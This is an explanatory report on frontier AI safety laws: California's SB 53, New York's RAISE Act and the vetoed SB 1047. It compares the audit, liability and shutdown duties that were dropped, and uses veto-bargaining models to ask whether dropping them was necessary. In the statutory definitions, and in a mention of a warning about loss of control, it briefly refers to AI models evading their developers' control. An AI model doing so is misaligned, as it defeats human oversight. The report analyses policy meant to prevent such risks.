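# Whether frontier AI laws could have been enacted without dropping audits, liability and shutdown duties

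## What was dropped from the bills, and what became law?

California and New York each have a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, and she and the legislature amended it in March 2026. Both laws require the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is the company's own account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents to the state. A state can enforce disclosure laws like these, but they set no outside standard for how safe a model must be.

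SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed, would have required outside audits, reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and the ability to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, and SB 53 included an audit requirement for part of that summer. Neither state's law has any of these provisions today, though Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026. Supporters and critics of the two laws disagree about whether legislators could have kept some of the provisions. The answer depends partly on what each provision would have required companies to do.

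### Which companies and which harms

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called model weights. Legislators in both states set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations for this training. A company that has trained a model above the threshold, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

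Computing power is used as a proxy for danger. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasoned that AI progress comes mostly from scale, so the most advanced models at any time are generally those that took the most computing power to train. They also conceded that the amount needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Newsom had warned when he vetoed SB 1047 that smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous as large ones.

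The harms at issue are rare and very large. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the enacted text, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Chatbot scams, biased hiring tools and bad medical advice fall outside this definition unless they reach that scale.

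Legislators aimed so high for two reasons. One was the evidence staff gave them. In their July 2025 analysis, staff described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. They also described a drug-discovery system that generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours once researchers set it to reward toxicity. A year earlier, the committee had opened its analysis of the previous bill, *SB 1047* (2024), with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of a loss of control that could end in human extinction.

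The other reason was restraint. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto advised legislators to ask what risk AI adds beyond older technologies such as search engines. Staff acknowledged that there was little proof of the worst outcomes, and quoted the *International AI Safety Report* on the resulting dilemma that early rules may turn out to be unnecessary, while late ones may come after the damage. By setting a high threshold of harm and covering only a narrow class of companies, legislators could act on uncertain evidence while leaving most of the industry alone.

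### How a bill becomes law in each state

A California bill starts in either the Senate or the Assembly. Committees hear it and can rewrite it, the full house votes, and the other house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, but cannot edit its policy terms. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but California legislators almost never do. The last entry for the earlier bill in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) is dated September 29, 2024, and lists the Senate's consideration of the veto as pending.

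Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025. It passed the Senate on May 28 and the Assembly on September 12, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate concurred the next day by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29. In California, a bill's author who fears a veto has to make concessions before the last vote, so those concessions appear as amendments.

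After both houses of New York's legislature pass a bill, the governor can ask for changes in return for signing it. If legislative leaders agree, the governor signs the original bill and the leaders introduce a second one, called a chapter amendment, that makes the agreed changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) uses the RAISE Act to explain this process. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 under such an agreement, the legislature passed the chapter amendment in March 2026, and she signed it on March 27. The RAISE Act "as passed" and the RAISE Act "as amended" are therefore very different texts. The amended text takes effect on January 1, 2027.

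### What the dropped provisions would have required

The fullest set of duties is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that went to Newsom. From January 2026, the bill would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year and give the auditor unredacted material. The auditor would have assessed the developer's internal controls, listed any violations and signed a report. The developer would have published a redacted version, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one.

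In that audit, the auditor was to check compliance with all of the bill's safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. In July 2025, the Assembly committee added a narrower compliance audit to SB 53, in which an outsider would have checked only whether a developer was following its own protocol. This audit was not due to begin until 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. By September, the same committee listed it among the provisions that the bill's author had removed to meet opponents' concerns.

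Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, roughly what a prudent person would do in the same position. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care both before training a model and before using or releasing it. To decide whether a developer had done so, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The bill made these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could have followed its protocol fully and still lost in court if the protocol was poor.

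The attorney general would have enforced this duty and could have sought damages, punitive damages and injunctions. The bill did not require the state to wait for a disaster before suing. It would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its users, and let courts disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid paying.

Even without these clauses, a person injured by an AI system can still sue the developer for negligence under ordinary tort law, but must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act expressly preserve existing rights and remedies. But ordinary tort law mostly applies after harm has occurred, and it depends on a victim who can afford to sue. Causation is also hard to prove when someone else has misused the model, because the developer can blame that person.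 California gave up a standard of care written for this industry and a public official who could enforce it early.

The shutdown duty was more modest than its nickname, the "kill switch", suggests. Before training began, a developer had to be able to halt the training run, the model and every derivative of it that the developer controlled. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics called the duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Limiting it to models under the developer's control met at least part of the open-source objection. The bill did not specify any event that would force a shutdown. Each developer had to set its own conditions for a shutdown, taking account of possible disruption to critical infrastructure, and then follow its protocol as written. Operators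 of large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed had much the same rule on releasing models. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not have deployed a frontier model when deployment posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. "Deploying" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance. Developers would not have needed a license. They would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court and sought a fine or an injunction.

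The Future of Privacy Forum loosely labels this clause "strict liability". Strict liability makes a party pay for harm however careful it was, whereas the New York clause depended on whether a risk was unreasonable. The act also gave injured people no new right to sue. If someone else used the model to do harm, the developer was responsible only if its own conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented it.

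SB 1047 capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and at 30 percent for later violations. These fines applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Apart from fine-tuned versions of existing models, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the lowest caps were about $10 million and $30 million. New York's legislators wrote the same two figures into the RAISE Act as fixed caps. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to $100 million, and up to $300 million for later violations.

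### What a developer must do now

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. A large frontier developer must publish its framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, which SB 1047 did not require.

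Such a law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the common shorthand "transparency-only" is inaccurate. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or, in the words of the statute, "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If a company's framework promises outside testing for biological risks before every release, and the company skips the testing to meet a launch date, it has broken the law, even if it openly admits what it did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), "They will be making those public, and then they will have to follow them."

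The law also has clear limits. A company that never promised outside testing can skip it without breaking the law. A company can also remove an inconvenient promise from its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents and publish a basic report on each model, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

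New York's amended act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of this language but also has features that California's law lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners, and it must pay a share of the cost of oversight. A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the system and can write rules, including further reporting and publication requirements. California's agency has no comparable power, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

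### The five versions compared

The entries below come from the legislative texts. The July 2025 column comes from the committee's analysis of SB 53 and the amendments the committee proposed that month.

| | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | SB 53 as of July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted (2025) | RAISE Act as passed (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Yearly from 2026, covering all the bill's safety duties | Yearly from 2030, covering the developer's own protocol | None; framework describes any use of outside assessors | None | None; framework describes any use of outside assessors |
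| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general can seek damages and injunctions | Attorney general can seek a civil penalty | Attorney general can seek a civil penalty | Duty to implement appropriate safeguards; attorney general can seek fines and injunctions | Attorney general can seek a civil penalty |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to halt models it controls | Developer must disclose whether it can | None | None | None |
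| Release ban | Yes, for unreasonable risk of critical harm | None; developer must explain a decision to deploy despite catastrophic risk | None | Yes, for unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Unspecified in the July 8 text | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury |
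| Coverage test | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost; also some costly fine-tuned models | Over 10^26 operations, with a $100 million revenue threshold | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Over $100 million spent in total on training frontier models (over 10^26 operations and $100 million each, or distilled from one for over $5 million) | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue |
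| Whistleblowers | Employees, including officers and some contractors and advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle critical safety risks | None | None |

SB 53 became stronger in at least one respect. Its injury threshold for catastrophic risk fell from 100 people in July to 50 in the enacted text, which brings more scenarios within its scope. The row on incident deadlines understates how much the enacted laws differ from the earlier bills, because the definition of an incident also changed. Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, the theft of a model's weights was reportable once it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under both enacted laws, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, or if some other part of the definition applies. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, but the deadline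 will apply less often.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, does not require audits. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but it does not have to hire any. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had no audit duty either, and no whistleblower section. Two published accounts differ from these texts. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the act's obligations. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, says that the original act required a yearly independent audit and protected whistleblowers, and that the March 2026 amendment removed both.

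The confusion about the audit duty probably comes from an earlier draft. The Senate bill went through two rounds of committee amendments before it passed, and MultiState attributes the audit and whistleblower clauses to "earlier drafts and the initial proposal". Hochul's chapter amendment removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%, but the audit duty was already gone when the bill reached her.

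## What do the two sides claim, and what would test it?

Supporters and critics of the enacted laws disagree about what would have happened if legislators had refused to drop the most demanding duties. The supporters' argument has three premises:

1. Neither governor would have signed a stronger bill.
2. A disclosure law is better than no law.
3. A disclosure law makes a stronger law more likely later.

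Wiener defends the first premise from experience. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), he described SB 1047 as a liability law and said, "That didn't fly." After the veto he started again with the two parts he considered least controversial, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, and added the disclosure duties once the governor's expert group had reported. Few people know the negotiations better, but Wiener made the concessions himself, so he has a reason to believe they were necessary. His evidence is a single veto of a bill that combined all the contested duties.

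Hamid Ekbia, who directs an AI policy institute at Syracuse University, is more tentative. In Munoz's *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate* (2025), he called SB 53 "perhaps" the best law available in an anti-regulatory climate, but complained that it relies on whistleblowers instead of making companies liable.

Wiener accepts a limit to the second premise. He told Frazier and colleagues that a watered-down federal law would be a problem if it preempted, or displaced, state laws. Such a law could be worse than no federal law if the state laws it displaced were stronger.

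Support for the third premise comes mostly from policy institutes. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building an evidence base. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian institute, expects public information about AI risks to allow "more evidence-based and proportionate responses". That is a weaker claim than the premise, because legislators could also conclude from better evidence that they need no further rules.

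The critics' argument also has three premises:

1. A stronger bill was within reach.
2. Other governments copy the weak law, so it becomes the standard.
3. Once companies have the settlement they want, legislators have nothing left to trade.

When Newsom signed SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press reported that critics thought the state's leaders had left loopholes in it. The paper suggested that New York's bill, then awaiting Hochul's decision, may have withstood lobbying better. Hochul's amendments later removed the bill's release ban, so New York's example shows only that a legislature would pass such a ban.

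Both sides accept part of the second premise. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and New York then copied most of its language. The two sides disagree about whether New York would otherwise have enacted a stronger law.

The title of journalist Benj Edwards's article, *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* (2025), comes close to the third premise. The article also reports that companies were still pushing for a federal law to preempt state rules. If so, they did not yet have everything they wanted, and Congress still had more to trade than state legislators did.

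The critics need only their first premise to show that the concessions went too far. If that premise is false, they must rely on the other two to show that passing no law would have been better than passing a weak one, which is much harder.

### What "necessary" can mean

The concessions may have been necessary for any law at all, for a law in 2025, or for a law under Newsom and Hochul. The first claim is the strongest, because it implies the other two. If Newsom would never have signed an audit duty but his successor would, then dropping audits was necessary for a law under Newsom but not for one a few years later. A supporter and a critic could agree on this and still disagree about whether to wait.

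The answer can also differ between a single provision and the whole package. A governor might accept any one of audits, liability and a shutdown duty, but veto a bill with two or more of them. Legislators could then have kept any one provision, but would have had to drop the other two. A veto of the whole package would not show which provisions could have been enacted alone.

Dropping a provision was necessary if, at the time, there was no version of the bill containing it that the legislature would have passed and the governor would have signed. This is hard to show, because the versions that could have become law may include some that nobody drafted, such as a bill with an audit duty but lower fines, or one that covered only the three or four largest companies.

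Legislators, however, had to act without knowing which bills the governor would sign. A concession was needed if the governor would have vetoed the bill without it. It was prudent if, given what legislators knew at the time, the risk of a veto outweighed the value of the provision they gave up. A concession can be prudent without being needed, and this happens easily in a model of bargaining.

### How far can legislators push a governor?

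Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model in 1978. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews it and its extensions. One player, the agenda setter, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the other player either accepts it or keeps the status quo. Each player prefers policies closer to its ideal, so the second player accepts any offer at least as close to its ideal as the status quo is.

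If AI bills lie on a line from 0 (no law) to 1 (the strong law that legislators want), a governor whose ideal is 0.3 is equally far from no law and from a bill at 0.6, so he will sign anything up to 0.6. Legislators who know this will pass a bill at 0.6. Passing one at 0.3 would give the governor exactly what he wants and get them half of what they could have had.

But a law at 0.3 could be the best that legislators could do. If the governor's ideal is 0.15, he will sign nothing above 0.3. The enacted law's content therefore cannot settle the dispute without evidence of the governor's limit. His enthusiasm is one clue, because a governor at his limit barely prefers the bill to no law. Newsom's praise for SB 53 suggests that he had not reached his limit, although governors praise most of the bills they sign.

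The number of vetoes is a poor guide to what the governor would have signed. If legislators know his limit, they never exceed it, and he shapes every bill without vetoing any. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that 2025 was the first year in which none of his bills was vetoed. A senator would have that record whether he judged the governor's limits accurately or asked for too little.

The order of moves also matters. With New York's chapter amendments, the governor makes the offer. If legislators must accept it or get no law, a governor with an ideal of 0.3 will propose 0.3, and they will accept. The law is then half as strong as before, even though everyone wants the same things. Legislators can avoid this if the bill they first passed was at 0.6 or below. They can then refuse the changes, because the governor would rather sign that bill than have no law.

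The model represents the legislature as one player and each bill as a single number. But a bill's author needs colleagues' votes, and the tightest limit on what can pass may be in a committee or on the floor. A governor may also care much more about one provision than another of similar strength.

### When legislators do not know the governor's limit

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the agenda setter knows the other player's preferences and makes only one offer. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) argue that many applications require relaxing both assumptions.

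Suppose legislators think the governor's ideal is either 0.3 or 0.15, so the strongest bill he would sign is either 0.6 or 0.3. He would sign a bill at 0.3 in either case, but one at 0.6 only if his ideal is 0.3. If legislators put the chance of that at 40%, the stronger bill is worth 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on average, which is less than the certain 0.3. They should pass the weaker bill, even though there is a 40% chance that he would have signed the stronger one, in which case their concession was prudent but unnecessary.

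In this example, the bold bill is the better choice only if the chance of facing the reluctant governor is below 50%. Cameron and McCarty derive a general formula for this threshold when the legislature wants more than either type of governor would sign. They divide the gap between the two types' ideals by the distance from the status quo to the more willing governor's ideal. Here that is 0.15 / 0.3, or 50%.

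The threshold depends on how good the safe bill is. If the reluctant governor's ideal is 0.25, he will sign a bill at 0.5, and legislators should try for the bold bill at 0.6 only if the chance of facing him is below about 17%. If his ideal is 0.05, the safe bill is worth only 0.1, and the bold bill is better as long as that chance is below about 83%. People who think disclosure laws achieve very little should therefore favor more risk, and a critic and a supporter who agree about Newsom could still give legislators opposite advice.

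Governors can exploit this uncertainty. Cameron and McCarty show, in a version of the model with veto threats, that a president may threaten to veto a bill he would sign, and that Congress concedes more after a threat. They report strong support for this version in data on presidents from Truman to Clinton. A record of Newsom or Hochul threatening a veto would therefore be evidence, but not proof, that a concession was needed.

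An actual veto is not proof either, because a governor may veto a bill he prefers to no law if he expects a softer one to follow. Suppose a governor whose ideal is 0.3 receives a bill at 0.5. If he signs, he ends up 0.2 from his ideal. If he vetoes, he ends up 0.3 away if no other bill follows, but exactly at his ideal if legislators return with a bill at 0.3. He does better on average with a veto if he thinks the chance of the softer bill is above one in three. Cameron (2000), as summarized in the review, calls this a strategic veto.

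California's veto of SB 1047, followed by a weaker law, fits that pattern. It is also consistent with the governor having found SB 1047 unacceptable from the start. The veto alone does not show that he preferred no law to SB 1047, so the supporters' first premise needs better evidence.

### When to refuse half a loaf

The critics' other two premises are about later years. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2016) extends Romer and Rosenthal's model to two periods. The law passed in the first period becomes the status quo in the second, and an election may change who proposes laws and who can veto them.

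A weak law can make a friendly governor less willing to sign a strong bill later. On the same line as before, suppose the next governor's ideal is 0.5. If there is no law yet, legislators can get that governor to sign a bill as strong as 1. If a law at 0.3 is already in force, the governor is only 0.2 away from it and will sign nothing above 0.7.

A hostile governor reverses the result. If the next governor's ideal is 0.1, legislators who start with no law can get only 0.2. A law already in place at 0.3 would survive, because legislators would refuse to weaken it. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that reformers gain by holding back if they expect to keep the power to propose and to face a sympathetic veto holder. If they expect deadlock, they do better to take what they can get now.

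Public attention can have a similar effect. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite an environmental coalition that opposed the 2009 American climate bill partly because people might think a "landmark" law had solved the problem.

This model gives a clear mechanism for the critics' claim, but it assumes each governor's ideal stays fixed, while supporters expect disclosures to change it. With a law at 0.3 in force, a governor will sign a bill at 0.6 only if his ideal is at least 0.45. Incident reports and published frameworks would therefore have to move a governor's ideal from 0.3 to 0.45 before legislators could get the 0.6 bill they might have had at the start.

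Politicians also have other reasons to refuse a compromise. The political scientist John Gilmour, in *Strategic Disagreement*, argues that they worry about betraying loyal supporters, losing their advantage on an issue before an election, and making it harder to get everything they want later. He adds that, as a result, important legislation that could have passed did not.

Anderson, Butler and Harbridge (2014) tested several of these motives in *Legislative Holdouts*. They asked state legislators to name their preferred gas tax, then offered a compromise halfway between that figure and the current tax. *Why Do Legislators Reject 'Half-Loaf' Compromises?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, reports that 23% of 257 legislators rejected the compromise. Fear of punishment by primary voters was a key predictor of rejection. The researchers had also expected more refusals from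 legislators who thought future colleagues would share their views, but they do not list this among the main predictors. The vote was hypothetical and only about 5% of those contacted responded, but the result suggests that legislators may not often hold out for the long-term reasons that critics give.

Whether they should hold out is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let a strong law be worth 1 and no law 0. Let *w* be the value of a weak law, *q* the chance that legislators later upgrade it to a strong one, and *p* the chance that holding out produces a strong law. Accepting the weak law brings *w* for certain, plus the remaining value if the upgrade comes. Holding out is worth *p*. Accepting is therefore better when

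*w* + *q*(1 − *w*) > *p*.

If *w* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.5, *q* must exceed 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. If *w* is 0.1 and *p* is still 0.5, *q* must exceed 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44.

If *w* is 0.3, supporters do not need their third premise. Even if the weak law reduces the chance of a strong one from 50% to 30%, accepting it is still slightly better than holding out. If *w* is 0.1, a fall from 50% to 43% is enough to make holding out better. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much good a disclosure law does.

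Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment. That suggests a low *w*, but the scores measure how well the law's text matches the principles, not how much harm the law prevents.

The formula ignores delay, so it leaves out any harm that a weak law prevents while legislators wait for a strong one. Suppose that a strong law would take three years to arrive on either path, and that benefits are counted over ten years. With *w* at 0.3 and *p* at 0.5, accepting brings 0.3 a year for three years, then an expected 0.3 + 0.7*q* a year for the next seven. Holding out brings nothing for three years, then an expected 0.5 a year. The required *q* falls from 0.29 to about 0.10. With *w* at 0.1, it falls only from 0.44 to about 0.40.

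The formula also assumes that legislators who hold out and fail get nothing, but California's legislators still got SB 53 after the veto. If the weak law always remains available, holding out is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*w*, and accepting is better only if *q* is greater than *p*, meaning that the weak law improves the chance of a strong one. That condition favors the critics. The true case is probably between these two extremes, because a change of governor or a federal preemption law could have made the weak law unavailable. A serious AI accident could have changed all of these chances.

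### How to judge claims about what would have happened

Nobody can observe how a governor would have acted on a bill that legislators did not send. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon 1991) argues that researchers can still assess claims about what would have happened if they state the alternative explicitly and support it with general theories and relevant facts. For example, they can test the claim that Newsom would have signed SB 53 in September 2025 if it had kept the July audit clause, but "California could have done better" is too vague to test.

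Fearon's second requirement, cotenability, is that the imagined change must be compatible with everything else the argument holds constant. If keeping the audit clause had led companies to campaign harder against SB 53, or lost the bill votes in the Assembly, one could not assume that it would have reached Newsom with the same support. Fearon expects small changes, such as a single policy decision, to meet this requirement more easily than large ones. Keeping the audit clause is a small change compared with both states refusing every compromise until 2027.

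Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, adds several tests. The alternative should be one that decision-makers actually considered or came close to choosing. Predictions should be short-term, and the analyst should ask whether other people's reactions would have led to the same result anyway. For example, Newsom might have asked for the audit clause to be removed in August. Levy also warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more likely after learning that it happened. This makes the enacted laws look more inevitable than they were.

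By these standards, researchers can test the critics' first premise much better than their other two. Claims about single provisions still need care. Under Fearon's method, arguing that liability was a bigger obstacle than audits requires imagining at least two bills, one with liability but not audits and one with audits but not liability.

The alternative is to compare real cases, such as Illinois and its audit law. Fearon warns that real cases may differ in other ways that affect the result. Illinois, for example, had a different governor and two earlier state laws to build on.

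Details of the negotiations and comparisons between states could help show whether the concessions were needed. Later bills, the use of disclosures and the history of other laws could help show whether a weak law makes a stronger one easier or harder to pass later.

| Evidence | Favors supporters if | Favors critics if |
|---|---|---|
| Why a provision left the bill | The governor or a decisive group of legislators refused to accept it | The author removed it before anyone with the power to block the bill objected |
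| Narrower versions of the provision | Negotiators offered them and the governor refused | Nobody offered them |
| Companies' positions | Companies whose support mattered would have turned against the bill | Companies accepted the same duty in another state, or already met it voluntarily |
| States with similar politics | They tried to enact the provision and failed | They enacted it |
| Later bills | Legislators restore the dropped duties | Legislators copy the disclosure law and stop there |
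| Use of the disclosures | Legislators rely on them to justify stronger duties | Opponents cite the existing law as a reason to do no more |
| Laws in other fields that began weak | Legislators usually strengthened them | They usually stayed weak |

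## Did California have to drop liability, shutdown and audit duties?

In September 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that contained liability, shutdown and audit duties. A year later he signed SB 53, which contained none of them. The duties were dropped at different times, which complicates the simplest explanation, that they caused the veto and Wiener therefore had to drop them all. Wiener gave up liability and the shutdown duty before he added disclosure rules to SB 53, so Newsom never had to decide on either of them separately. An Assembly committee added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025, but it was removed about six weeks later, and no legislator took credit for removing it.

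### What Newsom objected to

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

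He did not mention audits, liability or the shutdown duty, though his complaint about stringent standards could cover all three. But he also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face severe and enforceable consequences, which is compatible with some form of liability.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 are hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53, which also singles out the largest models and ignores whether a system makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. If these had been his decisive objections, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. But by September 2025, SB 53's duties were much lighter than SB 1047's, and experts he had appointed had supplied the analysis he asked for. The lighter duties are the more obvious reason he changed his mind. This suggests that he found SB 1047 as a whole too strong, but it doesn't show which of its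 duties he would have accepted on their own.

Senator Scott Wiener complained that he had learned of Governor Newsom's objections too late. He wrote in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that he would have welcomed this input while "there was time to make changes to the bill". If that is accurate, the two sides had not bargained over a narrower version of any duty, so Newsom had not refused one.

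Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he had made major changes to the bill on open-source models and the shutdown duty, mostly in response to open-source developers. The bill still failed, which helps explain why he was so cautious with SB 53.

The legislature could not realistically have overridden Newsom's veto of SB 1047. An override needs the votes of 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. SB 53, a much weaker bill that many observers expected Newsom to sign, passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Those totals were only three and two votes above the override thresholds. Overriding the veto would have taken nearly as many votes for a far more controversial bill, and many Democrats would have had to defy a governor of their own party.

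### Who lobbied for and against SB 1047

The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organizations registered opposition to SB 1047. Opponents included the trade association TechNet, partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that some prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, were also uneasy.

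Many of the opponents' arguments were about liability. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes a fear that companies like Meta would limit their liability by no longer releasing their models openly, leaving startups that could not afford to build their own models with nothing to work with. According to Fortune (2024), Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem".

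The bill's supporters included some AI startups and two of the field's most cited researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that support approached 80% in polls, including some that supporters and opponents ran jointly. He said in Zeff's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (2025) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, praised parts of the bill but never formally supported it.

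Opposition to SB 1047 also came late. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he had sent drafts to people who later fought the bill, and that some of them had called it reasonable. He heard very little for about three months after introducing it. A legislator in that position cannot easily tell which clauses will draw opposition, and by the time he finds out, amendments may not be able to repair the bill's reputation. Wiener said both sides had come to attribute things to the bill that were not in it.

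The campaign is better evidence about liability than about audits. The complaints described a year later in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* were that liability would stifle small companies and, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail when people misused their products.

### What the governor's experts recommended

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Wiener said the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it.

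In June 2025, the group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group favored transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". In July, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted its case for outside evaluation at length. The group argued that disclosure is not enough because developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand the risks of their own technology. It also argued that far more people are willing to look for risks than any company employs, and that these people have more varied backgrounds and no commercial ties to the developer.

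The group cited the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted serious harms. It argued that better outside assessment could have given policymakers solid evidence sooner and so reduced the long-term damage. It also expected verification to reward careful companies by exposing their competitors' shortcuts.

The critics' best evidence on audits is that experts Newsom had chosen, some of whom had opposed SB 1047, called outside assessment "essential" less than a year after he vetoed that bill. He would have found it awkward to veto SB 53 for following their advice.

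But the outside evaluation the group described differed from SB 53's audit. Bommasani and colleagues wrote about thousands of people searching models for dangers. The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* reports that they also wanted a legal safe harbor for the researchers who do this. SB 53's auditor, hired by the developer, would have checked only compliance with the developer's own protocol. Someone could support open testing and still think compliance audits would produce little except paperwork. People who commented on the group's draft also warned that evaluators lacked agreed standards and often could not get access to the models. Committee staff acknowledged this problem when they proposed the 2030 start date.

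Readers disagree about what the group said on liability. Transformer found no serious discussion of it in the report, while the law firm Farella Braun + Martel says the group recommended legal consequences for developers who hide known risks or release dangerous models. The passages that committee staff quoted fit Transformer's reading better, because they mention liability mainly as a risk that companies could reduce by showing they follow good practice. On either reading, the report gave Wiener a stronger argument for audits than for a new standard of care.

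### How SB 53 gained and lost its audit duty

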